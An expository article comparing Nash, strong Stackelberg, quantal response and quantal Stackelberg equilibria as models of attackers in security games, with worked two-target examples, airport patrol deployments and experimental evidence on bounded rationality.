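# Quantal response equilibrium and Nash equilibrium as models of attackers in security games

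## Security games and the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker

A security game is a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A defender has a few guards to protect a larger number of places, and an attacker picks one place to attack. Computer scientists have used the model to schedule police checkpoints, dog patrols and air marshals, and the resulting schedule depends on what the modeller assumes about the attacker. The traditional assumption is that he always attacks the target that is worth most to him. Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, rests on that assumption, as does the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, its counterpart for games in which the attacker watches the defender before he acts. Quantal response, the main alternative, assumes bounded rationality, in which the attacker makes mistakes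 but makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

### Targets, guards and payoffs

A pure strategy for the defender is one complete assignment of guards to targets, for example three guards at terminals 1, 3 and 6 of an eight-terminal airport. A pure strategy for the attacker is a single target. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, so a defender who plays one draws each day's assignment at random. Randomizing helps her because an attacker who learns a fixed schedule can attack a target it leaves unguarded.

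Three guards can be assigned to eight targets in 56 ways, and the number of assignments rises rapidly as the problem grows. The payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target was guarded, so the modeller can replace the list of assignments with one number per target, its coverage x, which is the probability that a guard protects it. If any guard can go to any target, the modeller needs only the coverages, which add up to the number of guards.

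*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) assigns four payoffs to each target. If the attacker hits an unguarded target, the attacker gets the reward R_a and the defender gets the penalty P_d. If the target is guarded, the attacker gets the penalty P_a and the defender gets the reward R_d. The model requires R_a > P_a and R_d > P_d at every target, so that extra coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two players' payoffs need not be exact opposites, as they would be in a zero-sum game. For example, a terrorist caught at an airport may still value the publicity.

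A player's expected utility averages these payoffs by how likely each one is. For an attack on a target with coverage x:

U_a = x·P_a + (1−x)·R_a

U_d = x·R_d + (1−x)·P_d

Yang and colleagues built an online game in which volunteers attacked one of eight gates. One gate had coverage 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so attacking it was worth 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or about 1.5 points on average.

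We can compare models of the attacker with a much smaller game. One guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and loses nothing otherwise. The attacker values A four times as much as B, and gets nothing if the guard catches him.

| Target | R_a (attacker, unguarded) | P_a (attacker, guarded) | R_d (defender, guarded) | P_d (defender, unguarded) |
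|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the coverage of A is x, the coverage of B is 1−x, because the guard is at B the rest of the time. Attacking A is worth 4(1−x) to the attacker and −(1−x) to the defender. Attacking B is worth x to the attacker and −x to the defender.

### Nash equilibrium

If the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy, the players in effect move simultaneously. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

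No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium here. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B, but then the guard would rather be at B, and the attacker would switch to A. Both players therefore have to randomise, and a rational player randomises only between actions that are equally good. The attacker is indifferent when 4(1−x) = x, which gives x = 0.8. If he attacks A with probability a, the defender loses 1−a on average by guarding A and a by guarding B, so she is indifferent when a = 0.5.

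In equilibrium, the guard protects A 80% of the time and the attacker chooses each target half the time. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.8. The guard's is −0.2 when the attacker goes to A and −0.8 when he goes to B, which averages to −0.5.

The defender's coverage in this example depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attack probabilities depend only on the defender's. If the defender's loss at B were 10 instead of 1, she would still cover A 80% of the time, but the attacker would hit B only one time in eleven. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proved that in any security game the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, the ones that minimize the attacker's best available expected utility (0.8 in the example). The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. This makes the game zero-sum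 without changing her equilibrium strategies; only the attacker's probabilities need rescaling.

A game can have several Nash equilibria, and players who choose strategies from different ones may not end up in equilibrium. The same trick shows that this problem doesn't arise in security games, where the equilibria are interchangeable. Any Nash strategy for the defender, paired with any Nash strategy for the attacker, is an equilibrium.

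### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Attackers with time to plan can watch the defender before they strike. A Stackelberg game models this by having one player, the leader, commit to a strategy before the other, the follower, responds. In a security game, the defender leads by committing to coverage probabilities. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guard will be on the day, and then picks a target. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is the defender's best commitment, assuming the attacker best responds to any commitment and breaks ties in her favour.

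In the example, the attacker attacks A when x is below 0.8, and the defender expects −(1−x), which improves as x rises. When x is above 0.8, he attacks B and she expects −x, which is worse than −0.8. At exactly 0.8, he gets 0.8 from either target and by convention chooses A, so she expects −0.2, the best she can do.

The attacker is assumed to break ties in the defender's favour because the defender may otherwise have no optimal strategy, even though a terrorist seems to have no reason to help the police. Suppose instead that he breaks ties against her, as the weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes. Coverage of 0.79 is then worth −0.21 to her, and 0.799 is worth −0.201. She can always do slightly better by moving closer to 0.8, but coverage of exactly 0.8 is worth only −0.8.

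In the same example, the usual argument for the convention is that the defender can take a little coverage away from A, so that the attacker strictly prefers A, and still get as near to −0.2 as she likes. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) traces this argument through the literature and finds it weaker than its popularity suggests. Ties are not rare, since an algorithm that wastes no coverage tends to produce them, and where guards must follow fixed schedules, the defender may have no small adjustment that makes the attacker prefer the target she wants. The argument also assumes that the attacker notices the small change in coverage. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated computer networks that an attacker who picks almost at random among near-equal targets can leave the defender much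 worse off.

The Stackelberg model requires the attacker to know less than the Nash model does. He needs to know only the defender's coverage and his own payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, he can't observe the defender's strategy and has to work it out, so he needs to know the defender's payoffs too. Korzhyk and colleagues call this assumption much harder to justify in practice and suggest that this may be why deployed systems use the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). In both models, the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs.

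### When the two solutions give the same coverage

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy, as the defender does in a security game, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This is easy to prove when the attacker breaks ties in her favour, because she can commit to her strategy from any Nash equilibrium, and his best response then gives her at least her equilibrium payoff.

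In the example, the defender's payoff is −0.5 in the solution where the attacker hits A half the time and −0.2 in the solution where the attacker always hits A. Coverage of A is 0.8 in both, so the 0.3 gain comes entirely from the change in the attacker's behavior.

In general games, the ability to commit can change the leader's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which the row player earns 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, where she plays her first row. If she can commit, she mixes the rows equally and earns 2.5, even though her second row is worse than her first whatever the other player does. A police force in such a game would have trouble choosing a strategy, since it often cannot tell whether an attacker has been watching. Undercover officers are hard to observe, and some attackers will not try.

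In a security game, a schedule is a set of targets that one guard can cover together, such as the outbound and return flights of one air marshal. Zhengyu Yin and co-authors showed in 2010 that if a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it and leave out the rest, then every strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. They called this condition SSAS, for "subsets of schedules are schedules". It holds automatically if each guard covers one target at a time. Korzhyk and colleagues extended this work in 2011.

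The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an SSE coverage gave the attacker more than the minimax amount at his best targets. The defender could instead start from a minimax coverage and reduce it on exactly those targets, until each was worth slightly more to the attacker than any of the remaining targets. He would still choose among the same targets, but each would have more coverage than under the SSE coverage. The defender would therefore be better off, so the SSE coverage could not have been optimal. Reducing coverage this way requires the condition, because a guard must be able to skip one target and still cover the others.

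Without that freedom the solutions can differ greatly. In another of their examples, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker cares only about the first pair. The defender gains from an attack on target 1 (9 or 10, depending on whether it is guarded) and loses from one on target 2 (−3 or −2). If she commits to guarding the first pair half the time, he is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, the tie is broken in favor of target 1, and she expects 9.5. If they move simultaneously, she has no reason to guard the pair he ignores, so she always guards the first pair. He then prefers target 2, and she gets −2.

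Korzhyk and colleagues also generated games that violate the condition, and found that an SSE strategy fails to be a Nash strategy in only an extremely small share of them. When the attacker can hit several targets at once, however, the two solutions differ in a relatively large number of games.

The running example meets the condition and the slightly stronger requirements for a unique solution. A defender who believes the attacker is perfectly rational should cover A with probability 0.8, whether or not the attacker watches. The two equilibria can therefore serve together as one perfect-rationality benchmark, although they predict different attacks and so different losses.

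### ARMOR and IRIS

Los Angeles International Airport was the first major test. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the program used there, ARMOR. Since August 2007 it has chosen where the airport police put vehicle checkpoints, and since November 2007 where they send bomb-sniffing dogs. The police had previously alternated checkpoints, so that one active one day would be inactive the next, a pattern a patient observer could exploit. ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game with several possible types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, which security experts estimate. The airport meets the SSAS condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one target.

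Its sister program IRIS, which Tsai, Rathi and colleagues introduced in *IRIS*, schedules marshals for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The Service began limited use of the program in October 2009. The scale is far larger, with tens of thousands of commercial flights a day. Marshals must also fly complete tours that bring them home, so the condition does not naturally hold for them.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, compared the program's schedules with simpler ones. Across four games built from the airport's own models, three dog teams on the program's schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams spread uniformly at random gave −1.47. The calculation assumes that the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favour, so it shows how much the schedule gains against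 the kind of attacker it was designed for. The field evidence is weaker. Police found more weapons and drugs at checkpoints after the program arrived, but the number of checkpoints also varied over the period, and the people they stopped were mostly not terrorists choosing targets.

Yang and colleagues call perfect rationality "a reasonable starting point" for these first systems. Nobody had a record of airport attackers from which to estimate how they err, and assuming perfect rationality requires no such estimate. Most of the available algorithms also relied on an attacker who optimises exactly. Where the SSE coverage is also minimax, it limits what any attacker can expect to gain, rational or not.

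The SSE calculation does not limit what the defender can lose. At 0.8 coverage of A, she loses 0.8 on average if the attacker goes to B, four times the loss in that calculation, and his expected payoff is the same as if he had gone to A. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, argues more generally that human attackers may not notice small differences in expected utility and have no reason to break ties in the defender's favor.

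## Quantal response equilibrium and what it adds to Nash equilibrium

Psychologists studied people's failure to notice small differences long before game theorists did. In the experiments behind the work of Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They rarely erred when the difference was large, but their answers became closer to random guesses as it shrank. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players in a game compare the expected utilities of their actions in the same way.

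### From noisy judgement to the logit formula

Luce's simplest rule gives each option a probability equal to its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain why the rule is awkward when payoffs replace intensities. It breaks down for negative payoffs, such as the penalties common in security games. It also reacts to changes that should not matter, such as a bonus the attacker receives whatever he does. Two targets worth 1 and 3 get probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, but with a bonus of 10 the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54.

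The other approach, which goes back to Thurstone, avoids both problems. Suppose the attacker perceives the expected utility U of each target with a random disturbance ε on top, divided by a positive number λ. He attacks A when

U_A + ε_A/λ > U_B + ε_B/λ, that is, when ε_B − ε_A < λ(U_A − U_B).

The probability of an attack on A is the probability that the difference between two random disturbances is less than λ times the difference in expected utility, where λ is the precision parameter. When λ is large, the disturbances have little effect on the attacker's choice, and as λ approaches zero, they determine it almost entirely.

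Modellers usually assume that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution. Each of two targets is then equally likely to have the larger disturbance, so the attacker attacks two equally good targets equally often and the better of two unequal targets more than half the time. Without some restriction of this kind, a modeller could choose disturbances that reproduce any behaviour.

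The shape of the distribution settles the exact formula. Normally distributed disturbances give the probit model. The logit formula comes from the extreme value distribution, under which a disturbance falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)). Suppose target j draws the disturbance z. Another target k looks worse than j if its own disturbance is below z + λ(U_j − U_k). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other targets, and averaging over z, gives

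P_j = ∫ e^(−z) · exp(−S·e^(−z)) dz = 1/S, where S = Σ_k exp(−λ(U_j − U_k)).

The sum S runs over every target, including j itself, which contributes 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λU_j) gives the usual form:

P_j = exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k).

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected utility, so payoffs can be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. With two targets, the odds of attacking A rather than B are exp(λ(U_A − U_B)). If the guard in the two-target example covers A 60% of the time, the attacker's expected utility is 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so he attacks A with probability 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.993 at λ = 5. If she covers A 78% of the time, the difference in expected utility falls to 0.1, and these probabilities fall to 0.52 and 0.62.

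The logit formula is one example of a quantal response function, a rule that turns expected utilities into choice probabilities. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) sets four conditions that any sensible such rule should meet. Every action must have positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected utilities. Raising one action's expected utility while the others stay fixed must raise its probability, and an action with higher expected utility must be more likely than one with lower expected utility.

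The disturbances may represent errors of perception, or tastes that the modeller cannot see, such as a particular attacker's envy or fondness for risk. On the second reading, the attacker makes no mistake, because he maximises a utility that is partly private. The formula is the same in both cases, so it is hard to distinguish a careless attacker from one with unusual motives using choice data alone.

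### The equilibrium

The logit formula describes one person's choice when the expected utilities are fixed. But in a game, the value of attacking A depends on how often the guard is there, and the guard's choice depends in turn on the attacker. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, accounted for this by requiring that each player respond to the other's actual choice probabilities, errors included.

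Take any game with finitely many players and actions, and let σ stand for a complete list of the players' mixed strategies. Given σ, every action has an expected utility. Feeding these utilities into the quantal response functions yields a new list of mixed strategies, P(U(σ)). A QRE is a list σ* that this procedure returns unchanged:

σ* = P(U(σ*)).

Nash equilibrium has the same structure, with exact best responses in place of P. In both, players' beliefs are correct, so a player in a QRE makes errors in choosing an action but correctly predicts how often the other player errs.

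At least one QRE always exists. Replacing each player's mixed strategy with their quantal response to the others' strategies maps the set of mixed-strategy profiles into itself. This map is continuous because quantal responses change smoothly with the other players' strategies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point, which is a QRE.

McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that logit QRE approach Nash equilibria as λ grows without limit. If one action stays worse than another by at least a fixed amount d, its probability relative to the better one's is at most exp(−λd), which goes to zero. The limit therefore puts no probability on inferior actions, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. However, some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit QRE.

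The limit also selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. At λ = 0 there is only one QRE, in which every player chooses uniformly at random. As λ rises, a continuous path of equilibria leads from that point to one particular Nash equilibrium. This selection matters little in security games, because their Nash equilibria are interchangeable.

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision as if a separate agent made it, with newly drawn payoff disturbances. Where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the modeller can solve the game backwards by computing the last mover's choice probabilities, using them to find the previous mover's expected payoffs, and repeating these steps back to the first move.

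### Two targets and one guard, with errors

Let a be the probability that the attacker chooses A, and x the coverage of A. Attacking A rather than B gains the attacker 4(1−x) − x, or 4 − 5x. Guarding A rather than B gains the defender 2a − 1. If both players have the same λ, the logit QRE solves two equations together:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4 − 5x)))

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2a − 1)))

At λ = 1 the solution is a = 0.72 and x = 0.61. With coverage of 0.61, A is worth about 1.56 to the attacker and B about 0.61. For this gap of 0.95, the first equation gives a = 0.72. When 72% of attacks are on A, the defender gains 0.44 by guarding A, and the second equation gives x = 0.61.

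The table gives the solution for several values of λ, and again with the attacker's prize at A doubled from 4 to 8.

| λ | Attacks on A (prize 4) | Coverage of A (prize 4) | Attacks on A (prize 8) | Coverage of A (prize 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

As λ increases, coverage rises steadily towards its Nash value, while the probability of an attack on A rises from 0.50 to a peak of about 0.73 near λ = 1.4 and then falls. A more precise attacker exploits gaps in A's coverage more reliably, but he also faces a more precise defender, who leaves him less to exploit. The attack probability returns to its Nash value slowly and is still 0.57 at λ = 10.

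The two right-hand columns show the own-payoff effect. In the Nash equilibrium, doubling the prize at A changes only the defender's coverage, because the attack probabilities depend only on her payoffs. In the QRE, the probability of an attack on A rises, as most people would expect, from 0.72 to 0.87 at λ = 1.

This effect does not depend on the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues (2005) proved it in a game of the same form for every quantal response function that meets their four conditions, and their argument carries over directly. The attacker's probability of choosing A is a curve that falls as coverage rises, and the defender's coverage is a curve that rises with the probability of an attack on A. The two curves cross once. A bigger prize raises the attacker's curve at every level of coverage below 1 and does not change the defender's curve, so the crossing moves up along the defender's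 curve, to more attacks and more coverage.

The defender in this calculation is as prone to error as the attacker. At λ = 1 she leaves A unguarded 39% of the time and loses 0.45 on average, although always guarding A would cut the loss to 0.28 against the same attacker. The assumption of equal error fits two volunteers in a laboratory better than a police force that uses an optimisation program.

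### What Nash equilibrium leaves out

The example shows what QRE adds to Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker never attacks a target that is worse than his best option, whether it is worse by a hundredth of a point or by a hundred points. In a QRE, he attacks it less often the worse it is. A player's own payoffs also affect how he randomises, whereas in a mixed Nash equilibrium they do not. Every action has positive probability, so a single attack on a target the attacker was expected to avoid does not contradict the model. Each player allows for the others' errors, which can change the best choice even for a player who makes few errors himself.

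Game theory had models of error before 1995, but they were used to select among Nash equilibria. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, supposes that players occasionally choose the wrong action by mistake, and keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive as the probability of these mistakes goes to zero. Roger Myerson's later refinement, properness, assumes that mistakes that lose more payoff are much rarer than those that lose less, which brings it closer to quantal response. In both, the errors shrink to zero and the result is a Nash equilibrium, which in the two-target game is still 0.5 and 0.8. In a QRE, the errors stay at the size set by λ and change the prediction.

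An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching. The definition allows small losses but doesn't explain how people come to make them. If A is worth 0.84 to the attacker and B 0.79, then with ε = 0.05 any choice is acceptable, including B every time. A quantal response to the same values chooses A more often than B. The ε-equilibrium condition therefore allows a range of behaviour, while QRE with a given λ gives a single prediction, at least in games like this one where it is unique.

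Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that beliefs are correct. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the example, a level-1 attacker expects the guard at A half the time and always attacks A. A level-2 guard expects this and always guards A, so a level-3 attacker always attacks B. In the standard version, players above level 0 choose without error but hold wrong beliefs about the others. QRE instead assumes that players hold correct beliefs but make errors in choosing.

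A pricing experiment by Capra and colleagues separates these models well. Two sellers each name a price between 60 and 160, both end up charging the lower one, and whoever named it sells more. Each wants to undercut the other, so the only Nash equilibrium has both at 60. Prices averaged 121 in a version where the higher-priced seller still sold 80% as much as the other, and about 69 in a version where that share was 20%. Goeree and colleagues (2018) report logit QRE predictions of 128 and 78, using a λ from an earlier experiment on a different game rather than one fitted to these prices. Level-k predictions were about 132 and 89. They matched the opening round of the 20% version, where prices averaged 88, but not the later fall as the players learned. Level-k looks better suited to a first encounter and QRE to players with some experience, which matters when modeling attackers who strike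 once.

### Matching pennies

The best-known test of the own-payoff effect has the same structure as the running example. Jack Ochs had pairs of people play an asymmetric version of matching pennies, in which one player wins 4 for a match on the first option and 1 for a match on the second, and the other player wins 1 for any mismatch. If a match means that the guard is elsewhere, the first player is the attacker and the second is the defender. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker again chooses the first option with probability 0.5, and the defender guards it with probability 0.8.

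McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) fitted logit QRE to Ochs's data. Turocy's *Doing statistical game theory* (2016) reproduced their estimates with modern software, but not their published overall measure of fit. The table gives his figures in terms of attacks and coverage. The values of λ are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because the fit uses money payoffs with a different exchange rate for each player.

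| Plays | Attacks on A: observed | Attacks on A: fitted | Coverage of A: observed | Coverage of A: fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.617 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.595 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.715 | 0.800 | Infinite |

For the first 48 plays, both players deviate from Nash in the direction that QRE predicts. The attackers favour the rich target and the defenders cover it too little. The fit in the third block is almost exact, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model had a free parameter in each block and only two numbers to match. The model also partly misses the first block, where the attackers' 0.527 is closer to the Nash value than to the fitted one.

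No value of λ produces the pattern in the last block, where A receives less than half of the attacks but is covered more than half of the time, because a defender who sees most attacks go to B should cover B more. The estimation returns Nash equilibrium as the least bad fit. The block has only four plays, so the pattern may be due to chance.

### Centipede games

Nash equilibrium makes a much starker prediction in centipede games. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, the first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 to the other, or pass. Every pass doubles both amounts and switches the larger one to the other player. The last mover would take 320 cents rather than pass and receive 160. Knowing this, the player before would take 160 rather than pass and receive 80, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes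 immediately.

Hardly anyone did. The table shows the share of players who took at each move, alongside the fit from Goeree and colleagues (2018), who used a single precision parameter of 1.16 for both versions. They chose a power rule based on Luce's formula because, with the amounts doubling, the logit formula would predict implausibly exact choices late in the game.

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
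|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
| Four moves, fitted | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Six moves, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Six moves, fitted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

In the fitted model, the last mover mistakenly passes 31% of the time, which would leave the first player with 640 cents. Passing at the third move is therefore worth 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 254 cents, against 160 for taking. A selfish player who allows for the other's errors should pass, and the effect grows towards the start of the game. An earlier explanation of early passing had credited some players with altruism, but *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* showed that QRE could account for the same behaviour without it. Small stakes don't explain the passing either. When later experimenters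 raised the potential payoffs to thousands of dollars, taking became more common, but immediate taking was still not the norm.

The model fits the overall pattern well but the third move poorly. At that move, 64% of players took, but the model predicts 37%. A larger λ would not fix this. At the observed rates, passing there was worth an average of 220 cents and taking was worth 160, so most players making a quantal response to correct beliefs should pass. Risk aversion may explain part of the gap, because most of the 220 comes from a one-in-four chance of 640.

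### Rival explanations of the same errors

Both kinds of experiment give clearer evidence against Nash equilibrium than for QRE. To separate the two, Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, compared five equilibrium concepts on the same data. The data came from 864 students at the University of Bonn, who played 12 two-by-two games, each with a single mixed Nash equilibrium. They played in 108 separate groups of eight, for 200 rounds each with changing opponents.

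Besides Nash and logit QRE, the comparison included three other models. In action-sampling equilibrium, players remember seven past choices by the other side and best respond to that sample, much as an attacker might after watching a checkpoint for a week. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare their own earnings from six trials of each option. In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel pulled towards whichever option would have earned more last time, with losses counted twice, and settle where these pulls cancel out, without optimising.

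Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance as the most accurate model, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash. The Nash predictions were sometimes far off, as in the first game, where one player was predicted to choose "left" 91% of the time and did so 69% of the time.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected computing errors behind this ranking and concluded that Nash fits clearly worst and the other four concepts about equally well. They also reanalysed older experiments and found that the other non-Nash concepts fit better than impulse balance once they included loss aversion.

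Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in a reply again titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four alternatives to Nash were tied. By their tests, all four beat Nash, both sampling concepts beat QRE over the full set of games, and no comparison favoured QRE. They conceded that the tests separate the four only weakly, and reported that adding loss aversion did not significantly improve QRE overall on their own data. More damagingly, they found that the best-fitting λ ranged from 0 (random choice) to 3.62 across the data sets that Brunner and colleagues used. The sample size in action sampling was no more stable, ranging from 1 to 12.

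Both sides agree that Nash equilibrium predicts poorly in these games, so that result is fairly secure. The case for QRE over other models of error is much weaker. QRE is practical because it applies to games of any size and describes an attacker with a single formula, but on this evidence people may well reach similar choice frequencies through a different mental process.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, later used the same 12 games to study play between AI models, collecting 201,600 decisions from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 series models. They proposed a version of QRE in which the players' choices need not be independent of each other. It fitted better than logit QRE on the human data and, in aggregate, on play between AI models, while logit QRE did better on human–AI pairings that the researchers had constructed with independent choices. However,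 the new version has a free parameter for every action of every player, which means four in a two-by-two game, where three numbers already describe the outcome frequencies completely.

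## Quantal Stackelberg equilibrium: an exact defender against an error-prone attacker

QRE is a poor model of a police force that uses an optimisation program, so most security papers that cite McKelvey and Palfrey apply the logit formula only to the attacker and assume the defender optimises exactly.

### Why only the attacker errs

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, justify treating only the attacker as error-prone on the grounds that the defender's strategy comes from a computer-aided tool, while attackers are people with biases and preferences. They also mention a practical obstacle to using QRE, which is that Turocy's efficient algorithm for computing it works only if all players err to the same degree.

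Yang and colleagues (2013) add that the attacker sees the defender's strategy before he acts, so noise in her choice cannot help her. Any noisy rule for placing the guard produces some coverage that she could have committed to deliberately, so her best commitment is at least as good as the noisy rule.

A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) is the defender's best commitment against an attacker who responds quantally to it. If q_i(x) is the logit probability that he attacks target i when the coverage is x, she chooses x to maximise

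U_d(x) = Σ_i q_i(x) · U_d,i(x_i), where U_d,i is her expected utility from an attack on target i.

The definition needs no tie-breaking rule. Rahman and colleagues point out that the logit formula gives exactly one response to every coverage and that this response changes smoothly with the coverage, so a best coverage always exists.

The assumption that the attacker errs is separate from the assumption that the defender can commit to a strategy. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantal Nash equilibrium, in which the attacker errs and the defender makes no errors but cannot commit. The table compares all five concepts in the two-target example, with λ = 5 for any player who errs.

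| Concept | Who errs | Defender commits | Coverage of A | Attacks on A | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nobody | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| SSE | Nobody | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| QRE | Both | No | 0.78 | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Quantal Nash | Attacker | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| QSE | Attacker | Yes | 0.71 | 0.91 | −0.33 |

Without commitment, an exact defender does worse here (−0.50) than one who errs (−0.43). An exact defender randomises only if the attacks split evenly, which returns coverage of A to its Nash level of 0.8. In the QRE, the defender's errors keep coverage of A slightly lower, which draws more attacks there. So the argument that noise can only hurt the defender depends on her being able to commit.

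The QSE coverage is not a best response to the attacks it produces, 91% of which are on A. If the attacks stayed where they were, the defender would lose only 0.09 by always guarding A. But the attacker would see the change and move to B, and the defender would lose 0.99. Because a QSE is the maximum of a single function rather than a fixed point like a QRE, algorithms that search for fixed points cannot find it.

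### The best coverage in the two-target example

In the example the defender's objective reduces to

U_d(x) = −(1−x)·q − x·(1−q), where q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4 − 5x))).

At the SSE coverage of 0.8, the attacker is indifferent, so he splits his attacks evenly for any λ. The defender then gets −0.50 instead of the −0.20 that the SSE calculation predicts.

She can do better by making A a little more tempting. At λ = 5 the best coverage of A is about 0.71, which makes A worth 1.18 to the attacker and B 0.71. He now attacks A 91% of the time. She loses more per attack on A, 0.29 on average instead of 0.20, but she avoids most of the attacks on B, and her payoff rises to −0.33.

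| λ | Best coverage of A | Attacks on A | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.98 | −0.25 |
| Infinite (SSE) | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

At λ = 1, coverage has little effect on which target the attacker chooses. The defender gives up more coverage of A than she did at λ = 5, but a third of the attacks still go to B, and she gains only 0.05 over the SSE coverage. Against a completely random attacker, she loses 0.50 whatever she does.

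The defender in this example would rather face a more precise attacker, because he is easier to lure to the target where an attack harms her less. This isn't a general rule. In the simulated computer network that Rahman and colleagues studied, the defender did worst against a moderately error-prone attacker. Her best payoff was −47.3 at λ = 0.1, fell to −51.2 at λ = 0.5, and then rose towards the SSE value of −48.9.

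They also prove that the QSE payoff approaches the SSE payoff as λ grows, as long as the defender can get arbitrarily close to the SSE payoff with commitments to which the attacker has a single best response. As with QRE and Nash equilibrium, this is because the attacker almost never chooses inferior targets once λ is large. But λ has to be larger when the gap between the targets is smaller. Coverage of 0.79 makes A better than B by only 0.05, and an attacker with λ = 20 would still choose B about 27% of the time.

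### Why the defender's problem is hard to solve

Substituting the payoffs and the logit formula into the objective gives

U_d(x) = Σ_i θ_i e^(−β_i x_i) (α_i x_i + P_d,i) / Σ_i θ_i e^(−β_i x_i),

where θ_i = exp(λR_a,i), β_i = λ(R_a,i − P_a,i) and α_i = R_d,i − P_d,i. The coverages must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the number of guards.

Those constraints are simple, but the objective isn't concave, so an algorithm that climbs uphill from a starting point may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The objective isn't concave even in the two-target example. A concave function's value at a midpoint is at least the average of its values at the two endpoints, but at λ = 5 the defender gets −0.84 from coverage of 0.9, and the average of what she gets at 0.8 and 1 is −0.75.

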